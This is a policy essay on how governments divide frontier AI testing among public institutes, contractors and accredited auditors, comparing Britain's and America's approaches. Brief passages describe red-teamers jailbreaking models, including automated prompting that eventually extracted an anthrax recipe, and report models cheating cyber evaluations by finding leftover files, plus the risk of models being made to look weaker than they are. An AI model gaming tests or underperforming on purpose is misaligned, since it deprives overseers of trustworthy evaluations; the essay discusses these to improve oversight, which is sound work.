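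The two organisations used different tasks, so a quirk in one set of tests is unlikely to explain the result. But they worked together and used similar methods to help models keep track of long attempts, so they could have made the same mistake. Irregular had also previously worked for the AI Security Institute under contract as Pattern Labs, the former name given in its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. METR provided a more distant check. The institute noted that METR's results suggested the pattern might not hold for all software engineering tasks, which was a reason not to generalise from hacking to everything else.

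Separate testing is useful only if the groups make some of their choices independently and can compare results in enough detail to explain a disagreement. It also costs more. At the institute's 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost about $10, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and repeated attempts. A government with little money may prefer covering a new danger to testing an old one twice. The institute has tried to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere.

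A second opinion is more valuable when a single result has large consequences. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standards for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside this process has the expertise and position to catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors, because several already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the defence department. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, which the paper describes as manageable.

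### A field that others can use

A government contract can also help a supplier develop skills and tools that it later uses for other clients. Britain's AI Safety Institute wrote in a contract notice, *AI Strategic Business Partner*, that it was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by hiring a series of partners to develop evaluations.

Irregular is a plausible example of the benefits. PublicTechnology reported that when the company was called Pattern Labs, its research team met weekly with one of the institute's researchers under a British contract. It later had its own private hacking tests to contribute to the joint study, and it now runs simulations on advanced models to look for dangerous abilities. The contracts probably helped, though the company might have grown without them.

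Two governments can use the same supplier. Eight months after its American agreement, Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which could then draw on a company that had already worked with another public testing body. The American agreement was unpaid and Scale was already an established company, so the example is better evidence that governments can share outside capacity than that they created it.

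Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the growth of organisations around the institute and the 2023 summit, such as Apollo Research and Faculty, with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the British economy. They do not separate the jobs that depended on the institute from those that would have existed anyway, so the figures don't measure how much public contracts contributed.

They propose that the institute help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Officials would then have a list of potential suppliers, and firms could use the certificate to win private work. This depends on agreement about what makes an evaluator competent. In mid-2026, the EU AI Office was still working on the related question of what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have when developers hire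 them. It sought advice on this in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

For public money to build a field, suppliers must also be able to reuse some of what they learn, but security limits this. A contractor that writes private tests for the EU may use its general experience in its next job, but not the questions. Software is easier to share. The British institute built Inspect, a free program for writing and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and they want it to become the industry standard, which would make it cheaper for new firms to start. But if every evaluator relied on Inspect, a fault in it could affect all their results, and separate testing would be less likely to reveal it.

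### Published data

Governments can also use what outside organisations publish. This costs almost nothing beyond the staff time to find, check and interpret the figures.

The AI Security Institute has done this with METR's work. Both organisations estimate the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In late 2025, the institute reported that this length was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* noted that METR had found a similar trend in software development. The agreement made it less likely that the trend was peculiar to the institute's tests.

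A later analysis by the AI Security Institute combined its results for 11 models with data on how 20 models performed on METR's tasks. The institute's results covered models released since April 2025, while the METR data went back to March 2023, before Britain had a government team that could have tested those early models. The METR data gave officials two more years of history, and they didn't have to create the tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute's conclusion that rapid growth was consistent across the "independent data we examined".

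Published data save money only when they measure what officials need to know. METR's software tasks, for example, can't show whether a model would help a novice grow a virus. Developers may also have trained their models on public test questions, which is a reason to combine public tests with private ones, as the EU AI Office plans to do.

### What supporters leave to government

Even companies that want more of this work accept that governments must keep part of it. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build tests like DualChem "over and over again" in any subject the government cared about, but he left the analysis and policy decisions to officials.

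The European Commission set a similar limit on part of its tender, where it wanted the contractors' briefings to add to the AI Office's own monitoring rather than replace it. The AI Security Institute gives a practical reason for keeping some analysis inside government. Working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about potential attackers, which state evaluators can use in their tests.

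This limit narrows the case for outsourcing. To analyse a chemistry benchmark properly, officials need to know whether the questions resemble the steps that matter in practice and whether the models had a fair chance to answer them. To judge this, a government needs at least a few specialists, even though their scarcity was a reason to outsource.

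## The case for government staff doing the work

Supporters of outsourcing accept that a government needs a few specialists of its own to interpret what it buys. Those who want public employees to do most of the monitoring reply that specialists lose their skill at testing unless they keep doing it, so experts hired only to read contractors' reports would become worse at judging them.

Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments should set up the monitoring themselves and subcontract parts of it, especially those that needed deeper technical expertise. They expected staff who measured AI systems to also advise other departments and deal with companies and universities on more equal terms. Tools built for one purpose could later serve another, and staff who worked near policymakers would be more likely to measure what policymakers needed to know.

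Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, and Whittlestone at a Cambridge research centre, so neither had a government budget to protect. Their proposal was also more modest than what governments now do. They wanted officials to examine commercial systems as an ordinary customer could and ruled out privileged access to a company's internal material, whereas Britain's institute now tests some models before their public release.

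The two authors saw an obvious risk that a government following their plan would create a measurement body that had no connection to decision-makers and did not produce the information they needed. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a named group of officials with a definite need.

Britain's AI Security Institute can at least reach decision-makers. Its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, in a letter the institute published as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day Burnham read parts of it to MPs. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. An outside group could have reached the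 same conclusion, but few contractors can put a finding before a prime minister and have it quoted in Parliament a day later. The letter may still not change policy.

### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark also worried about what would happen if governments left monitoring to others. University and think-tank projects that compared countries' AI strength lacked the data a government could obtain, and some might not last. Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions for a world where governments did not act. Some governments have since acted, so events have only partly tested the predictions.

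They predicted that companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release harmful technology, and that governments would have no tools to respond. The evidence is mixed. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The gaps don't show that companies were exploiting weak oversight, and officials know about them because a government built a testing team. But the institute has no regulatory power, so it tells companies what it has found and relies on them to fix it.

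The second prediction was that governments would know less and less compared with companies, be caught by surprise by new systems, and end up with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". An episode in June 2026 resembles this. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from everyone who was not a US citizen, and described this as a jump from no regulation to total control. This was an executive decision rather than a law. The United States already had a government testing centre at the time, so having one does not by itself prevent abrupt decisions.

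The third prediction, that private money would create monitoring schemes that served "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests", has held up best. Five years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that safety claims about AI still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies had chosen. That is an overstatement, because governments also do testing. But six American companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and this arrangement fits the prediction closely, whatever the quality of the auditors' work turns out to be.

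### The informed buyer

The worry that a government can lose the ability to judge its suppliers is much older than AI testing. In *Sharing Power* (1993), the American political scientist Donald Kettl argued that a government must be a "smart buyer", able to tell what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what it has bought. This is easy with office furniture, because there are many sellers and anyone can see that a chair is broken. Kettl found that contracting became much harder when there were few sellers and the quality of the work was difficult to observe, as in the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. AI evaluation has had both problems. In 2023 Britain repeatedly justified direct awards by saying that only one supplier could do the job.

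H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan used the phrase "hollow state" for a government that pays for public services but leaves others to deliver them. Their article *Governing the Hollow State* (2000) drew on their research into four American cities where networks of mostly nonprofit agencies provided mental health services. The networks performed better when they were stable and adequately funded, one central organisation coordinated them, and the government controlled the money directly. So a hollow state can work, but it needs competent management and lasting relationships. Contracts of two or three months, like Britain's first ones, leave little time to build such relationships.

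In *The Big Con* (2023), a book about governments' dependence on consultancies, Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argued that organisations learn by doing, so when an agency hires a consultant for a skill it lacks, its staff miss the chance to learn and the agency is even less able to do the task next time. Their evidence is mostly cases involving big consulting firms, which sell general advice to many departments at once. It does not show how fast a testing team would lose its skill, or whether a small specialist laboratory would have the same effect on its client.

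The main result of an evaluation report depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks, and has decided that success at half the tasks would be worrying. The contractor gives the model one attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 10%, which sounds reassuring.

An attacker, however, may be able to try many times without anyone noticing. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the model will fail at some tasks however often it tries. To find out how much lower, somebody has to run the extra attempts or read the records of the failures.

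The computing budget for each attempt matters in the same way, as the British institute's joint study with Irregular found. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's advice to always interpret a model's cyber risk in light of the test's budget. The institute also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A contractor on a fixed price pays for every additional attempt, so it saves money by stopping early. Even an honest contractor may therefore test too little, and the ministry cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the test was inadequate.

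Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. The New York Times watched four experts at the institute ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A tester who stopped after the first refusals could have truthfully reported that the safeguard held.

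An informed buyer would ask the hacking contractor for scores at several budgets, to see whether performance was still rising when the test ended. It would read a sample of the records to learn whether the model failed at the hacking or struggled with a badly configured tool. It might also repeat a few tasks with its own prompts. A ministry can write the request for scores into a contract without much expertise, but the other two checks need people who have run such tests recently. Even the request for scores might not have occurred to an official a few years ago, when larger budgets rarely changed a score.

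The ministry could instead pay a second contractor to check the first. This would catch some errors, but if the two disagreed, someone in government would have to decide which to believe. The informed-buyer argument therefore supports a public team that does enough testing to stay in practice, but it does not by itself show that the team should do most of the testing.

### What US rules reserve for officials

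American law addresses the same problem by identifying tasks too closely tied to public authority to contract out. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers work that requires discretion in applying government authority, or value judgements in making decisions for the government. It does not normally cover gathering information for officials or giving them advice, opinions or recommendations. Federal procurement policy has long barred agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions.

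The Trump administration rewrote the federal procurement regulation in 2025 to remove much of the text that no statute required. The rewrite could not change the 1998 definition because that definition is in a statute.

The definition allows contractors to do most of the work of AI monitoring. An outside laboratory can write questions, run them on models, analyse the scores and recommend a response. Officials have to decide which dangers the government will prioritise and what it will do about the results. They would also have to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the June 2026 executive order and whether to restrict its release. Scale AI's work on DualChem seems well within what contractors may do.

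An official who signs a contractor's recommendation without understanding it has still made the decision, so a rule of this kind is easy to satisfy on paper. To deal with this, the White House's procurement office issued guidance in 2011 asking agencies to supervise contractors more closely when their work came near an inherently governmental function, for instance when they helped develop regulations. Advising on the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous would probably count as such work.

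The guidance also introduced the idea of a "critical function", which is work an agency needs in order to keep control of its mission. Contractors may do some of it, but the agency must keep enough capable employees to remain in charge. This is close to Kettl's smart buyer, except that the agency itself judges how many employees are enough, which gives an agency with a small budget a reason to set the number low.

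### How Britain built its team

In a speech at Imperial College London, Britain's AI minister defended public expertise by recalling that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison suits the EU AI Office better than the British institute, because the Office, like the factory inspectors, has a law to enforce. But it still illustrates that rules achieve little if the state has nobody who can check whether companies follow them.

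The British team had one researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). DSIT's annual report (2026) put the technical staff at over 100.

The New York Times puts the government's total backing for the institute at £360 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) records that in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The announcement did not give the number of years this money would cover, so it is hard to compare with the £66 million a year that the institute already lists.

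The staff now do several things that the government once paid outsiders to do, and jailbreaking is the clearest case. The institute bought a "jailbreaking pipeline" from Faculty as part of a contract in January 2024. By May 2026 it had its own red team, led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, that got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

Trail of Bits provided the Taskforce's early hacking evaluations under contract. In 2026 the institute's own tests included a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that takes a skilled person about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The institute may well have built on what its contractors had taught it, in which case the early outsourcing helped create the public team.

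In April 2024, when the AI Security Institute was less than a year old, it tested publicly available models for hacking, chemical and biological knowledge, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. Its staff also built agents that, according to the institute, placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. The ranking is useful evidence of skill in getting a model to perform at its best, which determines whether an evaluation is any good.

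Having a government team also brought access to an unreleased model. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and The New York Times reports that security experts cited them widely. A commercial contractor might have worked as fast, but only if Anthropic had trusted it with the model.

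### The smaller American centre

The American centre has had far fewer resources. In April 2026, members of Congress asked for more money for NIST. Their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The centre's share of that was $10 million. ABC News calls the centre a "tiny" division in a report mainly about White House influence over its staff.

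NIST (2026), a budget presentation, proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million. Even with the increase, the centre would receive roughly a third of the British institute's annual funding.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The House science committee approved the bill in June. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

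The difference in budgets helps explain the two countries' choices. With $10 million, the centre can't employ chemists, virologists, hackers and enough engineers to build tests for all of them. Its unpaid agreement with Scale AI and its on-call suppliers for biology and chemistry are sensible ways to stretch that sum. They would be stronger evidence that outsourcing is the better model if the centre could have afforded to do the work with its own staff.

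### Public teams can fall behind too

A team inside government can still fall behind developments in AI. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the institutions that had to respond to it. Her researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models, so they lack some of what they need to know, however skilled they are.

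Pay makes it hard to keep people. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up packages worth millions at AI companies to join. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. That weakens the argument about learning by doing, because if a tester leaves for a company after two years, the company gets the expertise and the government must start again with someone new. Written methods and shared software such as Inspect preserve part of what was learned, but probably not an experienced tester's judgement of when a model could do better.

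Public bodies are not always more durable than outside ones, either. Andy Burnham's government disbanded the British institute's parent department in the summer of 2026. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of leading models. He asked ministers to reassure Parliament that the institute could keep up its momentum. The institute moved to the centre of government and has since received more money, so the disruption may have been slight. The American centre has fared worse. It has had three names in less than two years, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. Whittlestone and Clark were right that a legal mandate gives a public function some protection, but a government can neglect a body without closing it.

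Critics of in-house testing can also point out that Britain, with one of the largest public teams in the world, still buys a lot of outside help even as its staff grows. Its five evaluation and research contracts up to April 2024 were worth about £2.5 million. The five it awarded between July 2024 and October 2025 were worth about £8 million, though most of that was a single award to Rethink Priorities.

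The ten contracts combined are worth less than a sixth of the institute's funding for one year, although the institute also gives research grants. The government has invested mainly in its own team, which has probably made it better at buying outside work.

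## The case for dividing the work by risk and by stage

A government that tests models itself and also buys outside work, as Britain does, has to decide which tasks to keep. Stein and colleagues studied industries where officials have long faced the same choice, comparing nine systems for checking products or companies. They noted how much of the checking public bodies did in each system and asked what the industries with the most official involvement had in common.

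### Nine industries and who checks them

Eight of the nine systems are American. They cover the certification of civil aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of devices that emit radio signals, the auditing of listed companies' annual reports, the rating of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

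For each system, the researchers recorded who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They then rated the industry high, medium or low on seven features. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- harm to outsiders, based on the likelihood and impact of a related emergency in Britain's National Risk Register
- uncertainty about the risks, based on the length of the international technical standards and the share still in draft
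- the cost of verifying a company's claims, based on how invasive the tests are (an experiment in real conditions counts as high, a simulation as low)
- the sensitivity of the information, based on the strictest official secrecy rules that apply to it

The other three are market concentration, press attention (measured by the number of Google News results) and how specialised an auditor's skills are (measured by salaries). Most of these measures are stand-ins, because the researchers could not get direct figures such as the average cost of an audit.

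The table gives the four criticality ratings, their mean (low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3), and the researchers' ranking of how much public bodies do.

| System | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verifying | Sensitivity | Mean | Public involvement (1 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | 2.5 | 1 |
| Civil aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.5 | 2 |
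| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 2.25 | 3 |
| Large online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.75 | 4 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | 1.75 | 5 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | 2.0 | 6 |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 1.75 | 7–9 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.5 | 7–9 |
| Securities ratings | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.5 | 7–9 |

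Public bodies are most involved where failures would do the most harm. In aviation, officials take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. A faulty radio device rarely does serious harm, and there are too many kinds for officials to test each one. Market concentration also matters, because officials can audit a handful of large firms more easily than thousands of small ones.

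The pattern is clear at the top and bottom of the table but weaker in the middle. Public bodies do less of the auditing for power grids than for online platforms, although power grids score higher. No single feature determines who does the auditing. For example, private auditors handle information about radio devices even though it is highly sensitive because of export controls.

Some of the ratings are also questionable. The stand-in for harm from medical software is an accident involving dangerous goods, and the stand-in for online platforms is public disorder. The paper's appendix lists both with a limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, but the researchers rated medical software high and platforms low. If medical software were rated low, its mean would be 1.75, level with radio devices, and one such change matters in a study of nine cases.

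A more important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the study describes who audits but does not measure which arrangement works better. They assumed that a system works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation shows the danger of that assumption, because a long-established division of work can still be a bad one. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

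### A rule for AI

Stein and colleagues turned the pattern into three steps for deciding who should do a particular audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive, or the company's claims are costly to check, the auditor should be independent of the company.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
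3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

Public bodies are usually independent but slow to expand. Specialists appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work because they want the government to choose them again, but tendering takes time. Auditors selected by the company can expand quickly but may be lenient in the hope of repeat business. The company's own staff know the product best, but they share the company's pressure to release it.

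The rule allows either officials or appointed specialists to do critical work. A government can therefore outsource even this work, as long as it chooses who does it.

AI as a whole has no settled place on the scale. Across all seven features, the researchers gave it a mean of between 1.7 and 2.86. That range runs from below defence contractors (1.86) to above nuclear plants (2.66), partly because experts disagree about how much harm AI could do. The researchers therefore considered each kind of audit separately:

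- **Model tests for critical risks:** Public bodies should be directly involved when a test concerns a danger such as a national security threat, needs gray-box or white-box access, and exposes sensitive information. The team could combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.
- **Standard benchmarks:** Private auditors can run these with black-box access, under public oversight.
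- **Governance audits:** Private auditors can check whether a company has sound procedures for finding and handling risks, again under public oversight.
- **Security audits:** Private auditors can check most of a company's defences against theft of its models and data. The exceptions are audits whose findings would harm the public if they leaked.

Public oversight here means accrediting auditors and setting quality standards, with consequences for auditors who fall short. The division of work between public bodies and private auditors can also change over time. In aviation and medical products, for instance, public bodies used what they had learned from years of access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, which let private auditors take over some of the work.

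Stein and colleagues left out audits of finished products, where the level of risk depends on the use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an independent check. They want lawmakers to set the criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm would be, and would not let outside verifiers decide which risks deserve regulation. A government that followed them would have to apply the first step to important uses of a model as well as to the model itself.

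In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that divides the work in much the same way. Public institutes would run gray-box or white-box tests, and accredited private bodies could audit security and governance. They note that this would be difficult for most countries, because an institute may get such deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction. Other governments would then have to rely on a foreign institute's results, which is also a form of outsourcing.

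*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) starts from facts similar to those Stein and colleagues cite but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Advanced AI changes quickly, and auditing it takes deep specialisation and often lasting access to confidential details. Stein and colleagues see uncertainty and sensitive information as reasons to involve public bodies directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that governments can keep up, and recommends that private auditors do most of the work under public oversight. It adds that this would stop any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether a public body can hire and keep enough specialists.

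### How many people a public body would need

Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many staff would be needed. In the top-down method, they estimated how many employees at each existing US regulator did auditing work, divided that number by the revenue of the industry it regulated, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the 2024 revenue of the American generative AI industry.

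The paper's estimate for aviation uses the regulator's staffing plan and divides each office's employees among its listed tasks. This gives about 1,820 auditing staff for an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or 29 people per billion dollars. At that rate, an industry the size of AI would need about 720 people, and the paper gives a range of 600 to 900.

The same method gave 100–200 people at the rate for medical devices, 250–400 at the rate for power grids and 1,250–2,000 at the rate for nuclear cybersecurity. The rates for radio devices, accounting and securities ratings, where public bodies leave most of the auditing to others, each gave fewer than 30. The nuclear figure is the least reliable because it scales up from only 36 people. Using the revenue given in the appendix, $0.36 billion, would produce an estimate of 2,500 instead.

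For a bottom-up check, the researchers sent a worksheet to AI auditing experts and received 11 replies. Three came from people at AI companies, three from regulators, two from universities and three from nonprofits. The resulting estimates cover the resources needed to audit one model within one to three years, if the risks are high:

- Automated benchmarks would take one to three people a week.
- Expert red-teaming, advanced tests of a model's abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects would each take 10 to 100 people a month.
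- Judging the evidence from all the model tests would take 3 to 20 people a month.

Excluding the benchmarks, this work totals 43 to 420 person-months per model, so a body that examined ten major models a year would need roughly 35 to 350 full-time staff.

Stein and colleagues concluded that the United States or the European Union might each need hundreds of auditing staff. Most would probably have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. They call their numbers rough and acknowledge that revenue is an imperfect guide to the demand for audits, since a company can double its sales without releasing another model.

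The study's staffing estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, which is at the lower end of what the study suggests for a much larger jurisdiction. To adopt the recommended division, the United States would need a far bigger public team than its present centre has, or would have to appoint and pay outsiders to do many of the critical tests.

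### Who should write the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines the development step on its own. This step includes working out how a harm could happen, finding ways to draw out the model's ability, and writing and scoring the questions. The memo compares four ways to organise this work.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
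|---|---|---|
| Public institute alone | Information security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does not help outside developers to grow |
| Public institute with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outside organisations with funding | Room to experiment; groups can repeat one another's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
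| AI companies | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less quality control |

The memo announces nine criteria for choosing a developer but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

- the subject expertise that the work requires
- whether it needs classified information
- how urgently the government needs the test
- how important it is that the developer has an incentive to prevent the harm

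The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the developer needs
- how much development costs
- the technical skill that the method requires
- how easily a public body can verify that the test works, which depends partly on documentation

The memo's examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how far the method follows a standard.

A government first identifies who is capable of developing the test, which excludes anyone without the necessary skill, money, clearance or access to the model. It then compares the remaining candidates on speed and independence. A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if the government could find out soon enough that the finished test did not work. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the work should go to whichever capable candidate can do it fastest.

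### A weapons test and a coding benchmark

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. Checking its answers requires classified knowledge, and the testers want white-box access to look for abilities that ordinary prompts would not reveal.

Under the rule from Stein and colleagues, this test is highly critical because the possible harm is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the results are themselves dangerous, and expert testing is expensive. Officials or appointed specialists with clearances should therefore collect and judge the evidence, with the developer's help. Few companies make such models, so the volume of work does not rule this out.

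Both steps in the memo favor developing the test inside government. Hardly anyone outside government is capable of developing it. Some people in private firms hold clearances, but large-scale development with classified material is difficult there, and impossible with the most sensitive material. Thurnherr and colleagues consider almost the same case and conclude that public institutes should develop the test in-house, with help from government weapons experts.

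Both schemes leave open how much of the evaluation needs secrecy. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating this, because much biological testing concerns ordinary laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps people make a weapon using unclassified information, and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests as well.

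A government could also split the question-writing for a single evaluation between a university and cleared officials, but the schemes include no rule for deciding who writes which questions. Someone with a clearance would have to decide, because an outsider cannot know which harmless-looking question touches on a secret.

A public coding benchmark is much easier to assign. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real software problems and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's solution works. University researchers built the original collection, and OpenAI then had professional programmers screen out faulty problems.

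Under the rule from Stein and colleagues, private auditors could run this benchmark with public oversight. It contains no secrets, needs only black-box access and is easy to repeat on many models. By the memo's criteria, many universities, nonprofits and companies could develop it. Even an AI company's conflict of interest would matter less than usual, because anyone could inspect the problems and rerun the checks. But the criteria do not clearly favour one kind of organisation.

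The stakes also depend on how a government uses the score. They are low if the score only fills in a chart in an annual report. But if officials used it to decide which models to restrict, a company could gain by making its model look weaker than it was, and inspecting the questions would not reveal this. Judging the result would then be critical even though developing the benchmark was routine, which is a good reason to consider the stages separately.

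The two schemes agree on both examples, but this is weak confirmation because Robert Trager, Merlin Stein and Amin Oueslati worked on both papers, and the memo adapts the earlier framework. Neither paper gives its criteria fixed weights, so officials still have to decide which matters more when urgency favours a contractor and secrecy favours the state.

### Whether the stages can be separated

Dividing the work by stage assumes that one organisation can build a test, another can run it and a third can judge the result. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that to interpret a score accurately, the judge may need to know the technical method, the test builders' expertise and how much access they had to the model.

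Developing a test and running it can also be the same activity. For example, a specialist trying to draw out a model's hidden ability may base each prompt on the model's last answer. This specialist needs similar access to the model for both.

Recent experience supports the objection. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might have to break into a simulated computer to read a secret file, but find a copy that the test's builders left elsewhere by mistake. The scoring program would record a success, and a judge who saw only the score would think the model had broken in. To find the error, someone would have to read the record of the attempt and know how the builders meant the model to solve the task.

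Thurnherr and colleagues answer mainly with documentation. They propose common standards for recording how developers build a test, how testers run it and what they find. Public bodies could also require AI companies to submit full reports on the tests they develop, and redacted versions for the public. Officials can more easily verify a test that follows established practice or that other researchers have replicated. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies need access to information held by private auditors as well as by the companies.

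*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise argues that how well policymakers can scrutinise an outside test depends partly on how well its creators document its development and use. Government institutes have begun to set common expectations. Guidance for outside evaluators from their international network, NAAIMES (2026), covers each step from choosing an evaluation to designing and running it. If contractors follow the same steps, officials can more easily see where a result went wrong.

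Documentation works well for facts that people know to write down, such as the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, but less well for mistakes that nobody noticed. The builders in the hacking example would not have recorded the stray file, because they did not know it was there. A reader would need testing experience to suspect the problem, which is another reason to have an informed buyer.

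Governments already separate the stages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute created tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

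Adan and colleagues also divide development into two parts, which makes the scheme more practical. One part is setting the framework, which means deciding what counts as harm, which measures and automatic scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. The other is supplying content for that framework, such as tasks, data or translations. A government that sets the framework can hire a contractor to write hundreds of questions and still understand the scores. If it outsources both parts, it may receive a score it cannot interpret. With DualChem, the American government kept at least some control of the framework, although chemists wrote the questions.

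However, controlling the framework does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the work but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at best partly independent. Many of these projects were poorly funded, so the finding may apply less to a rich state. But even a well-funded public institute that writes its own tests cannot run them on an unreleased model if the developer refuses access and the law does not require it.

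## The case for accredited auditors independent of companies and government

Having public bodies run the most critical tests works only if they test honestly and can report what they find. Some American reformers doubt that a government can guarantee this, and they are equally wary of testers whom developers choose. They want the government to check outside auditors' competence and independence, accredit those who qualify, and supervise their work. Officials would neither hire the auditors nor run the tests. American financial auditing already works roughly this way, with private firms auditing company accounts and an oversight board inspecting the firms.

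### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, published its version on 28 September 2026. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, point out that nobody lets carmakers or toymakers be the only judges of their own products' safety. They propose four steps:

1. A federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, directly oversees the firms that audit AI systems.
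2. A formal accreditation process sets minimum standards for auditors.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market.
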